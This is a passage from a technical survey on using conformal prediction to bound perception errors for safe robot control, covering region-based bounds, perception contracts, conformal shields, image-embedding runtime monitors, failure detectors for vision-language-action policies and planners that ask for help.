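On mountain car, using regions made the sets about a fifth smaller than the time-based ones but took five times as long to compute. With only two regions, the sets were much larger than the time-based ones. On the racing car, the areas differed by half a per cent, and the guaranteed distance from the wall rose by about a centimetre with regions. The region bounds also covered more test runs than required, probably because adding up the regions' miss probabilities is pessimistic, so there may be room for improvement.

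Branch merging made more difference on the racing car than the choice of bounds. With at most 25 branches, the calculation for five seconds of driving took 49 hours and guaranteed a distance of only 9 cm from the wall. With at most 100 branches, it took 109 hours and guaranteed at least 21 cm. Raising the limit to 500 tripled the time without improving that distance.

In the mountain-car tests, the network was trained on sharp images, but the calibration and test images were blurred in the same way. Geng and colleagues present this as a test under distribution shift, but for the conformal step there was no shift between calibration and test images. The experiment shows that calibration can compensate for training the network on different images, provided the calibration images match the test images.

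### Which region is the robot in?

Waite and Geng's regions depend on the true state. This causes no difficulty for their verification, which takes place before the robot runs and considers every state the robot could be in. But a robot looking up its error bound while driving has only its estimate, which may fall in a different region from its true state.

For example, suppose the error bound is 0.6 m within 5 m of the window and 0.1 m farther away. The robot estimates that it is 5.3 m from the window. If it is in the far region, its true distance is between 5.2 and 5.4 m. But it could also be in the near region, between 4.7 and 5.0 m from the window, because errors there can reach 0.6 m. To be safe, the robot has to consider both ranges, and it would miss the second if it used only the bound for its estimated region.

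*Formation-Aware Adaptive Conformalized Perception for Safe Leader–Follower Multi-Robot Systems* (Suganda and Hu, 2026) avoids the problem by defining the regions by the state estimate. Each calibration score is the largest error that occurred while the estimate was in a given region, so the robot can use its current estimate to look up the bound for that region.

In their March 2026 experiment, one simulated wheeled robot follows another and must keep it in its camera's view. The estimates get worse as the leader nears the edge of the image. The method defines three zones by how close the estimate is to the limits on distance and viewing angle. It permits a miss in 1 per cent of runs in the zone nearest the limits, 10 per cent in the middle zone and 45 per cent in the innermost. The margin changes smoothly between zones so that the robot's commands don't jump. A barrier condition uses this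 margin to correct the steering and speed.

| Margin | Successful runs out of 100 |
|---|---|
| None | 4 |
| Innermost zone's bound everywhere | 23 |
| Outermost zone's bound everywhere | 73 |
| Separate bound for each zone | 95 |

The small margin failed near the edge of the image. The large margin often left the robot with no command that met the barrier condition, even when the leader was clearly visible.

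The theorem guarantees success in only 44 per cent of runs, because the three miss probabilities add up to 56 per cent. Most of that 56 per cent comes from the innermost zone, where a large error rarely does harm but still counts as a failure in the proof. The proof also assumes that the estimate changes as smoothly as the robot moves, but a new image can make the estimate jump. As with Yang and colleagues, the test runs are much better evidence. Of 100 runs, 95 succeeded, which by the Clopper–Pearson method supports a success rate of at least 89.8 per cent with 95 per cent confidence.

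### Perception contracts

An error bound limits only the size of an error, but errors of the same size can have very different effects. If a person is 5 m away, an estimate of 4 m does little harm. If the person is 0.6 m away, an estimate of 0.55 m makes the robot stop, but an estimate of 0.9 m may let it continue. A perception contract instead specifies which estimates are acceptable for each true state.

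Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, give the definition. It starts from a set of safe states in which the controller could keep the robot indefinitely if it had perfect perception. The contract M assigns a set of estimates M(x) to each state x in this safe set, and must meet two conditions:

- Conformance: in state x, the network's estimate always falls in M(x), for every kind of lighting and weather that the contract covers.
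- Correctness: whichever estimate in M(x) the controller receives, its action keeps the robot in the safe set.

The robot stays safe if both correctness and conformance hold. Engineers can prove correctness by formal methods because it involves only the controller and the robot's motion, but they have to check conformance on data because it depends on the network and the camera. Earlier researchers have built contracts for lane keeping, drone landing and formation flight.

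A contract needs the true state as its input, so a robot can't use it directly while driving. Miao and colleagues therefore work backwards from an estimate to find all the states in which the contract would allow it, a set called the estimate's preimage. The two ranges of distance from the window were an example of such a set. The method then picks the riskiest safe state in the set, and the controller acts as if the robot were in that state.

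Their September 2026 paper tests this on a simulated car that must stay in its lane and keep its distance from the vehicle ahead. The 54 scenarios combine three roads, six kinds of weather and three controllers. The car was safe in all of them with perfect perception, but only in the nine with clear weather when it used ordinary image networks. The correction made it safe in 33 of the other 45, and the car took on average only 2.8 per cent longer than with perfect perception.

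In the remaining 12 scenarios, the set of possible states sometimes missed the true state. These sets came from a Bayesian neural network, which has random coefficients and so gives a range of answers for each estimate. On test data, the set contained the true state 91.2 per cent of the time. The theorem assumes that it always does, which Miao and colleagues accept no method based on data can ensure. A conformal step could at least give a known probability that the sets contain the true state throughout a run, by widening them until they did so in 95 per cent of calibration runs.

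The theorem also assumes that an action that is safe in one state is safe in every less risky state. This is plausible for braking behind another vehicle, but it can fail in the paper's own example, which measures risk by the distance from the centre of the lane. A car near the left edge and one near the right edge are equally at risk, yet they have to steer in opposite directions. If the set of possible states includes both, acting on the riskiest one can send the car off the road.

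### Where the true positions come from

To measure perception errors, engineers need the true positions. They can get these from motion-capture cameras in a laboratory or read them directly from a simulator, but on a street they don't know exactly where each pedestrian was. Yang and colleagues assume access to the true positions and suggest using a simulator.

To bound a camera's error, engineers need only a reference sensor with a known accuracy. If a laser scanner on the pavement measures positions to within 3 cm, they can calibrate the camera against the scanner and add 3 cm to the resulting bound. This works only where they can install a scanner, and a person hidden from both sensors doesn't appear in the data. In simulation the true positions are known, but the bound then applies to simulated errors. Waite and colleagues leave the step from simulation to the real robot to future work.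 Robust conformal prediction could allow for the difference between simulated and real errors if engineers had a way to bound it.

Rare errors take a long time to measure, whatever the source of the true positions. The minimum-sample formula requires 99,999 runs for a miss probability of one in 100,000. If each run is one delivery and the robot makes one every ten minutes, collecting them takes almost two years of continuous driving with a reference sensor.

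### Errors that last

A reflection that makes the network's estimate wrong in one image will usually do the same in the next. If it lasts three seconds, the robot gets 30 bad estimates in a row, and averaging them doesn't help because they are all wrong in the same direction. Calibration on single images can't distinguish between 30 bad images in every delivery and one delivery in twenty that is bad throughout, because 5 per cent of images are bad in both cases. Yang and colleagues multiply the probabilities for successive updates, which assumes that misses are independent.

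Waite, Geng, Suganda and their co-authors apply the same remedy as for forecasts and score each run by its largest error. This score also covers systems that combine several readings, such as the racing car's, because it uses the final estimate.

But one bad image now determines the score of a whole delivery, and an undetected person counts as an infinite error. With 199 calibration runs and δ = 0.05, the bound is infinite if the network fails to detect someone in ten or more of those runs, even for a tenth of a second. Engineers can restrict the score to people within a few metres, whom the network is less likely to miss, or combine the camera with another sensor. A larger margin doesn't help, because the robot can't keep its distance from a person it hasn't detected.

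### A new policy sees new images

Dean and colleagues pointed out in 2019 that when data collected with one controller is used to design another, the new controller will receive different images from those in the data. Adding a margin has the same effect, because if a robot keeps 0.7 m from people instead of 0.5 m, its camera captures them from further away and at other angles. Its estimation errors may therefore change too.

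Waite, Geng and their colleagues avoid this problem because they use the bounds only to verify a fixed controller. Their guarantee covers only that controller, and they leave data from a different one to future work. Suganda and Hu assume the calibration runs and the later runs use the same controller, but their controller contains margins that don't exist until calibration is complete, so the calibration runs must have used a different one. The small-step updates described earlier might help if engineers could limit how much a change of route alters the perception error.

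A bound that holds at every position, like that of Yang and colleagues, doesn't depend on the robot's route. In *Perceive With Confidence*, Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2025) likewise aim to calibrate object detectors so that the calibration stays valid when the robot visits different states. One way is to give each calibration building a single score, the largest error from any position a robot could occupy in it. This score bounds the error on every route through the building, and the rank argument then applies to a new building instead of a new run.

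This approach needs at least 19 buildings for a 5 per cent miss rate, and engineers can photograph each one from only a finite number of positions. The score also covers only what was in the building when they photographed it. A new policy can change the scene as well as the viewpoint, for example if people gather round a faster robot or step back from it, and the earlier photographs would not show this.

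## Reading the terms of a specification from images

Perception-error bounds work for measurements, such as the distance to a person. Other predicates are judgements, such as "a person is in the way" for the delivery robot or "the cup is upright" for a kitchen robot. These have no obvious unit, so engineers can't protect them with an extra margin in metres.

Evaluating a formula requires knowing which of its predicates are true in each state. Manganaris and colleagues describe the labelling function that provides this information by mapping each state to the predicates that are true there. A programmer can write this function for a simulator, where the exact state is available. A robot with only a camera needs a network to label its images, and the network will sometimes mislabel them.

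### Where the true labels come from

For a judgement, the conformal prediction set contains labels. The nonconformity score of a calibration image can be 1 minus the probability the network gave to the correct label. If the threshold for this score is 0.8, the set for a new image contains every label with a probability of at least 0.2. If the network gives "in the way" 0.7 and "not in the way" 0.3, the set contains both labels, so the robot can't tell whether its path is blocked.

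Calibration requires correct labels. In *Runtime Monitoring of Perception-Based Autonomous Systems via Embedding Temporal Logic*, Kapoor, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) computed the labels from the exact state in simulation. For recordings of real robot arms, they labelled the gripper "holding" when it was more than half closed and "released" when it then opened almost fully. Where the gripper position wasn't enough, they labelled the video by hand. The gripper rule would also label a gripper that had closed on nothing as "holding".

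If the labels come from people, the guarantee is about agreement with those people. Two annotators may disagree about whether someone two metres ahead and walking away is in the robot's way. If they disagree on 5 per cent of images, a network that always matches one of them is wrong 5 per cent of the time according to the other, and more calibration data won't show which annotator is right.

### Predicates made from pictures

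Kapoor and colleagues use reference images to define a predicate. A pretrained vision network turns each image into an embedding, a list of numbers that tends to be similar for similar scenes. The predicate is true if the embedding of the current image is close enough to that of a reference image. The usual temporal operators then apply to the predicate.

The distance limit is a conformal threshold computed from calibration runs. Each run's score is the largest distance among the frames where the predicate is actually true. With probability at least 1 − δ, the limit accepts every frame where the predicate is true in a new run. This guarantee doesn't limit how many frames are accepted where the predicate is false.

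That protection suits a danger that must never occur, because the monitor should not miss it. For a goal that must eventually occur, a false "yes" is the worse error. In a simulated driving task, the monitor recognised 93 per cent of goal frames with the conformal threshold, compared with 83 per cent with a threshold tuned for overall accuracy. But the share of its "at the goal" labels that were wrong also rose, from 13 to 21 per cent. Engineers could calibrate the threshold for goals in the opposite direction, using the smallest distance among the false frames of each run.

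### How one wrong label changes the verdict

An "always" formula is violated if its predicate is false at any instant, so one wrong label can make a satisfied formula appear violated. Similarly, one incorrect "docked" label can make "eventually reach the dock" appear satisfied when the robot never docked.

Kapoor and colleagues give an example with the formula "always: object not grasped". In four successive frames, the distances to the reference images are 0.327, 0.374, 0.403 and 0.427, and the limit is 0.409. The last distance exceeds the limit, so the formula is judged to be violated. This verdict is correct, because the gripper holds the object in that frame. But the third distance is only 0.006 below the limit, so a slight change in lighting might have led to the same verdict one frame early.

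A formula can also be satisfied when most of the labels are wrong. In all 15 recordings of real robot arms, the monitor found "holding" and then "released", in the correct order. But only 16.2 per cent of its "released" labels were correct, because an open gripper looks much the same before it picks something up as afterwards. The monitor recognised every true "released" frame but agreed with the true labels in only 16.3 per cent of all frames. These figures imply that it labelled practically every frame "released". This still satisfied the formula, which required only one "released" frame after a "holding" frame.

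Numerical predicates tolerate errors better, because errors in the margins don't grow when a formula combines the margins. *Vision-Based Runtime Monitoring under Varying Specifications using Semantic Latent Representations* (Hoxha, Schön and colleagues, 2026) uses this property to monitor formulas about the recent past from images. Engineers list basic statements, such as "the distance stayed above 0.5 m for the last K steps". A network predicts the robustness of each, and a single calibration gives lower bounds on the robustness of every formula that joins them with "and" and "or". For long time windows, these bounds were up to four times tighter than those from a network that predicts only the current margins and stores them.

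For yes-or-no labels, engineers can score each calibration run by the image that the classifier labels worst. With probability at least 1 − δ, all the prediction sets in a new run then contain the true label. The monitor reports "always clear" as true if every set contains only "clear", as false if some set contains only "blocked", and as undecided otherwise. It reports a wrong true-or-false verdict in at most a fraction δ of runs, but a single ambiguous image can leave a whole delivery undecided.

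### A shield for several possible states

Scarbro and colleagues apply prediction sets to shields. Their network classifies each image into one of finitely many states, and the conformal step produces a set of states that should contain the true one with probability at least 1 − δ. They first compute a shield as if the robot's exact state were known. The conformal shield then allows an action only if the exact-state shield allows it for every state in the set. This method doesn't require a model of how the world produces images.

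Suppose the delivery robot distinguishes three states, and the exact-state shield allows these actions:

| State | Allowed actions |
|---|---|
| Path clear | Straight on, left, right |
| Person ahead on the left | Right |
| Person ahead on the right | Left |

If the conformal step keeps every state with a probability of at least 0.15, three images might give these results:

| Clear | Person on left | Person on right | Prediction set | Allowed actions |
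|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.96 | 0.03 | 0.01 | Clear | Straight on, left, right |
| 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.03 | Clear, person on left | Right |
| 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.44 | Person on left, person on right | None |

For the second image, a shield that relied on the network's best guess would let the robot steer left, possibly into a person. For the third, it would let the robot steer right, with a 44 per cent chance that the person is on that side. Each state has a safe action, but no action is safe in both, so the conformal shield allows none. If the robot could also stop, and stopping were safe in both states, the shield would allow it.

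Some conformal methods can also output an empty set. Taken literally, the rule then allows every action, because the set contains no state that could forbid one. Engineers should instead treat an empty set as a stuck state.

### The taxiing study

Scarbro and colleagues tested the shield in a simulator, where a small wheeled robot stood in for an aircraft that must follow the centre line of a taxiway. The network sorts the aircraft's position into five bands and its heading into three, which makes 15 safe states. They collected 5,500 images from random positions and used 825 of them (15 per cent) for calibration.

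At each step the aircraft goes straight, left or right. The chosen manoeuvre happens with probability 0.9, and each of the other two with probability 0.05, to represent wind and faulty actuators. The aircraft fails if it leaves the taxiway or turns too far. The experiments used coverage levels of 95, 99 and 99.5 per cent and risk limits λ of 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, for runs of up to 30 steps.

In their model, the aircraft can easily get stuck. If it is at the far left of the taxiway and pointing left, it has to turn right, because going straight takes it off the taxiway and turning left rotates it too far. If it is in the same place but pointing right, turning right rotates it too far. So when the prediction set contains both headings, no action is safe for both.

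PRISM, a model-checking program, calculated the probabilities of failing, getting stuck and finishing. It replaced the camera and network with a table of how often each true state led to each prediction set on the test images. The baseline, a shield that relied on the network's best guess, never got stuck.

The conformal shield generally lowered the probability of failure. With 95 per cent coverage, the aircraft seldom got stuck and completed more runs than the baseline. With 99 and 99.5 per cent coverage, the larger sets left it stuck so often that it completed fewer runs than the baseline. The aircraft also got stuck more often under a stricter risk limit, but at 95 per cent coverage this effect was small and failures fell.

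These calculations treat the prediction set at each step as a fresh draw, so they leave out errors that last for several images.

### A guarantee for one action

Scarbro and colleagues aim for a local guarantee for each action. With probability at least 1 − δ, an allowed action should leave the aircraft at least one way to continue with risk at most λ. This assumes that, from the next step on, perception is perfect and the aircraft chooses the safest actions. They acknowledge that this is optimistic.

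They don't prove even this guarantee, because the calibration images don't follow the distribution that the shielded aircraft meets. The images came from random positions and were balanced across states, but a shielded aircraft visits some states far more often than others. The problem is circular because the policy changes its own data. They suggest collecting new images with the shielded aircraft, recalibrating and repeating, but leave open whether this would work. They also leave a guarantee for whole runs to future work.

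Stuck states weaken the local guarantee further, because the miss rate can be higher among the images for which the shield allows an action, just as it can be among deliveries that a monitor has cleared.

Misses also add up over a run, which is a larger problem. With a miss rate of 1 per cent per image, the delivery robot can expect six misses in its 600 images. If misses were independent, only about one delivery in 400 would have none. A miss does no harm if the allowed actions are also safe in the true state, but the coverage guarantee doesn't bound how often this is the case. The usual remedies are to set a far lower miss rate per image or to use a single score per run. Both would enlarge the sets, so the robot would get stuck more often.

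### Modelling the sensor

A shield can use earlier observations if it has a model of the sensor. The usual framework is the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), which extends a Markov decision process with the probability of each observation in each state. *Interval POMDP Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro and Mangal, 2026) treats the network's label as the observation, which avoids modelling the image. It uses labelled images to compute a Clopper–Pearson interval for the probability of each label in each true state.

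The shield keeps track of the probability of each state. In one of their examples, here with "clear" and "blocked" as the two states, the probability of "clear" is between 0.4 and 0.6 before the next image. The network then outputs "clear", which it does with a probability of 0.7 to 0.9 when the path is clear and 0.2 to 0.4 when it is blocked. Bayes' rule gives the new limits:

lowest = (0.4 × 0.7)/(0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.4) = 0.54

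highest = (0.6 × 0.9)/(0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2) = 0.87

An action that is safe only on a clear path is therefore allowed if the required probability is 0.5, but not if it is 0.6.

A new policy changes how often the robot visits each state, but not the probability of each label within a state. Scarbro and Mangal therefore argue that their intervals remain valid after a change of policy that would break the exchangeability of conformal scores. This is less certain when a state covers a range of positions, as in the taxiing study, because a new policy might keep the robot on one side of that range, where the images look different.

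They compared the two approaches on the taxiing problem, with 200 runs of up to 20 steps for each setting and the same learned controller. With each shield set for the fewest failures, and in the milder of two test conditions, the results were:

| Shield | Failed | Stuck | Finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conformal | 12.5% | 85.5% | 2% |
| Interval POMDP | 32% | 46% | 22% |

When they instead chose settings to maximize completed runs, the conformal shield completed 25 per cent of runs. A simpler POMDP shield, which used single estimates instead of intervals, completed 38 per cent. None of these results would be acceptable for an aircraft, but they suggest that history and probabilities help a shield avoid getting stuck. They assumed no distribution shift, so they didn't test the claimed advantage under a new policy.

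An earlier shield by Carr and colleagues tracks which states could have produced the observations so far, but not their probabilities. On the taxiing problem, it could not guarantee safety from any situation, and it blocked almost every run at the start. The interval method, however, was too slow for the two larger test systems, which have 82 and 344 states. Its theorem also multiplies the probabilities for each step, so requiring a 0.95 probability of safety at each step guarantees at most a 36 per cent probability of staying safe over 20 steps.

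### Policies that give no state estimate

A vision-language-action model is a network that takes images and an instruction, such as "put the cup on the shelf", and outputs motor commands. It does not output distances or state labels whose error engineers could bound. Engineers can add a separate estimator and shield, but much recent work instead tries to predict when the model will fail.

FAIL-Detect (Xu et al., 2025) needs no examples of failure. One of its scores comes from a probability model of the image embeddings in successful runs, and is high for images unlike the ones in those runs. SAFE uses the policy's internal activations. According to *SAFECAST* (2026), SAFE trains a small network to estimate the risk of failure from these activations at each step, and applies a conformal threshold that changes over the run. *SAFECAST* extends SAFE to handle distribution shift better.

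*FailureSpot* (2026) aims to find the moment at which a failure begins. It sets its alarm threshold using held-out successful runs, because scores can also rise and fall during normal work. If a new successful run is exchangeable with those, its scores stay below the threshold throughout with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee limits false alarms but not missed failures, so an alarm that never sounds would also satisfy it. Luo and colleagues calibrated their warning system on unsafe situations, so its guarantee limits missed failures rather than false alarms. *FailureSpot* also calibrates on tasks seen in training and tests on unseen ones, where the guarantee may not hold.

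None of these detectors checks a formal specification. *Progress Probes P²* (2026), for instance, counts a run as a failure if the policy doesn't reach a successful state within a fixed number of steps. This resembles an "eventually, before the deadline" requirement with no "always" requirement. If the delivery robot brushed past a child and docked on time, the run would count as a success and could enter the calibration data as an example of normal behaviour.

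The embedding monitor of Kapoor and colleagues checks a formula and can run alongside any policy with a camera. They compared it with the FAIL-Detect score on three simulated robot-arm tasks, using F1, which combines the share of events found with the share of detections that are correct. FAIL-Detect averaged 0.790. The monitor averaged 0.817 with a tuned threshold but 0.789 with its conformal threshold, so in this test it lost its small advantage when it used the threshold that provides the guarantee.

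An early alarm is useful only if something can still prevent the failure. *RESCUE* (2026) restores a robot and its policy to the state they were in when an alarm went off, tries different interventions, and compares the cost of completing the task after each. It concludes that engineers should evaluate monitors together with the interventions they trigger.

### Following directions through a building

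In vision-and-language navigation, a robot follows instructions such as "enter the second door" by choosing among neighbouring viewpoints or stopping. Feliren, Asyhari and Saputra (2026), in *ENCP*, published a method in September 2026 that gives a set of possible actions at each step. Their basic score is

(1 − probability of the correct action) / (2 − highest probability of any action).

As with forecasts along a trajectory, each calibration route contributes its largest score, so the guarantee covers all steps of a new route jointly. Dividing by the probability of the most probable action makes the sets larger when the policy is uncertain. With a threshold of 0.5, an action needs a probability of at least 0.475 to be included if the most probable action has 0.95, but only 0.2 if the most probable action has 0.4.

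They calibrated in buildings that the policy had seen in training and tested in new ones. For a policy called DUET and a coverage target of 90 per cent, calibration on pooled single steps covered 85.4 per cent of steps, with an average of 2.6 actions per set. The new method covered 96.5 per cent of steps, but with an average of 6.7 actions per set. Coverage of whole routes matched its target when they mixed calibration and test routes at random, but fell short in most cases when they tested in new buildings.

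The robot can ask for help when the set is large. Without help, DUET completed 71.2 per cent of routes. In a simulation where the helper always knew the correct action, a robot that asked whenever the set had more than eight actions completed 91.1 per cent of routes and asked 32.3 per cent of the time. When it asked for help with any set of more than one action, it completed 98.8 per cent and asked 68.7 per cent of the time. Help changes what the robot sees next, so the theorem doesn't cover the assisted routes.

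The method doesn't check a formal specification either. It counts an action as correct if it is the next move on a reference route, and its map of viewpoints doesn't include people or collisions.

### Planners that ask for help

KnowNo, which Ren and colleagues introduced in 2023, applies the same idea to language models that plan a robot's actions. Suppose someone tells the delivery robot to "take the parcel to the office" in a building with two offices. The robot asks which one if the prediction set contains both, and goes straight to the office if the set contains only one. As Feliren and colleagues describe it, KnowNo calibrates on the lowest confidence over a whole plan, so the guarantee covers all its steps together. KnowNo outputs a plan, with no formula to check it against.

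The instruction translator of Sundarsingh and colleagues also asks for help, but it consults a second language model before the user. They point out that earlier planners of this kind rely on the user alone, and so interrupt the user often when the required success rate is high. The translator outputs a formula that a separate planner can try to satisfy, so engineers can tell whether a mistake arose in translation or in planning. It doesn't address perception, so if the formula contains "pick up the red box", the robot still needs a way to determine from its images whether it has done so.
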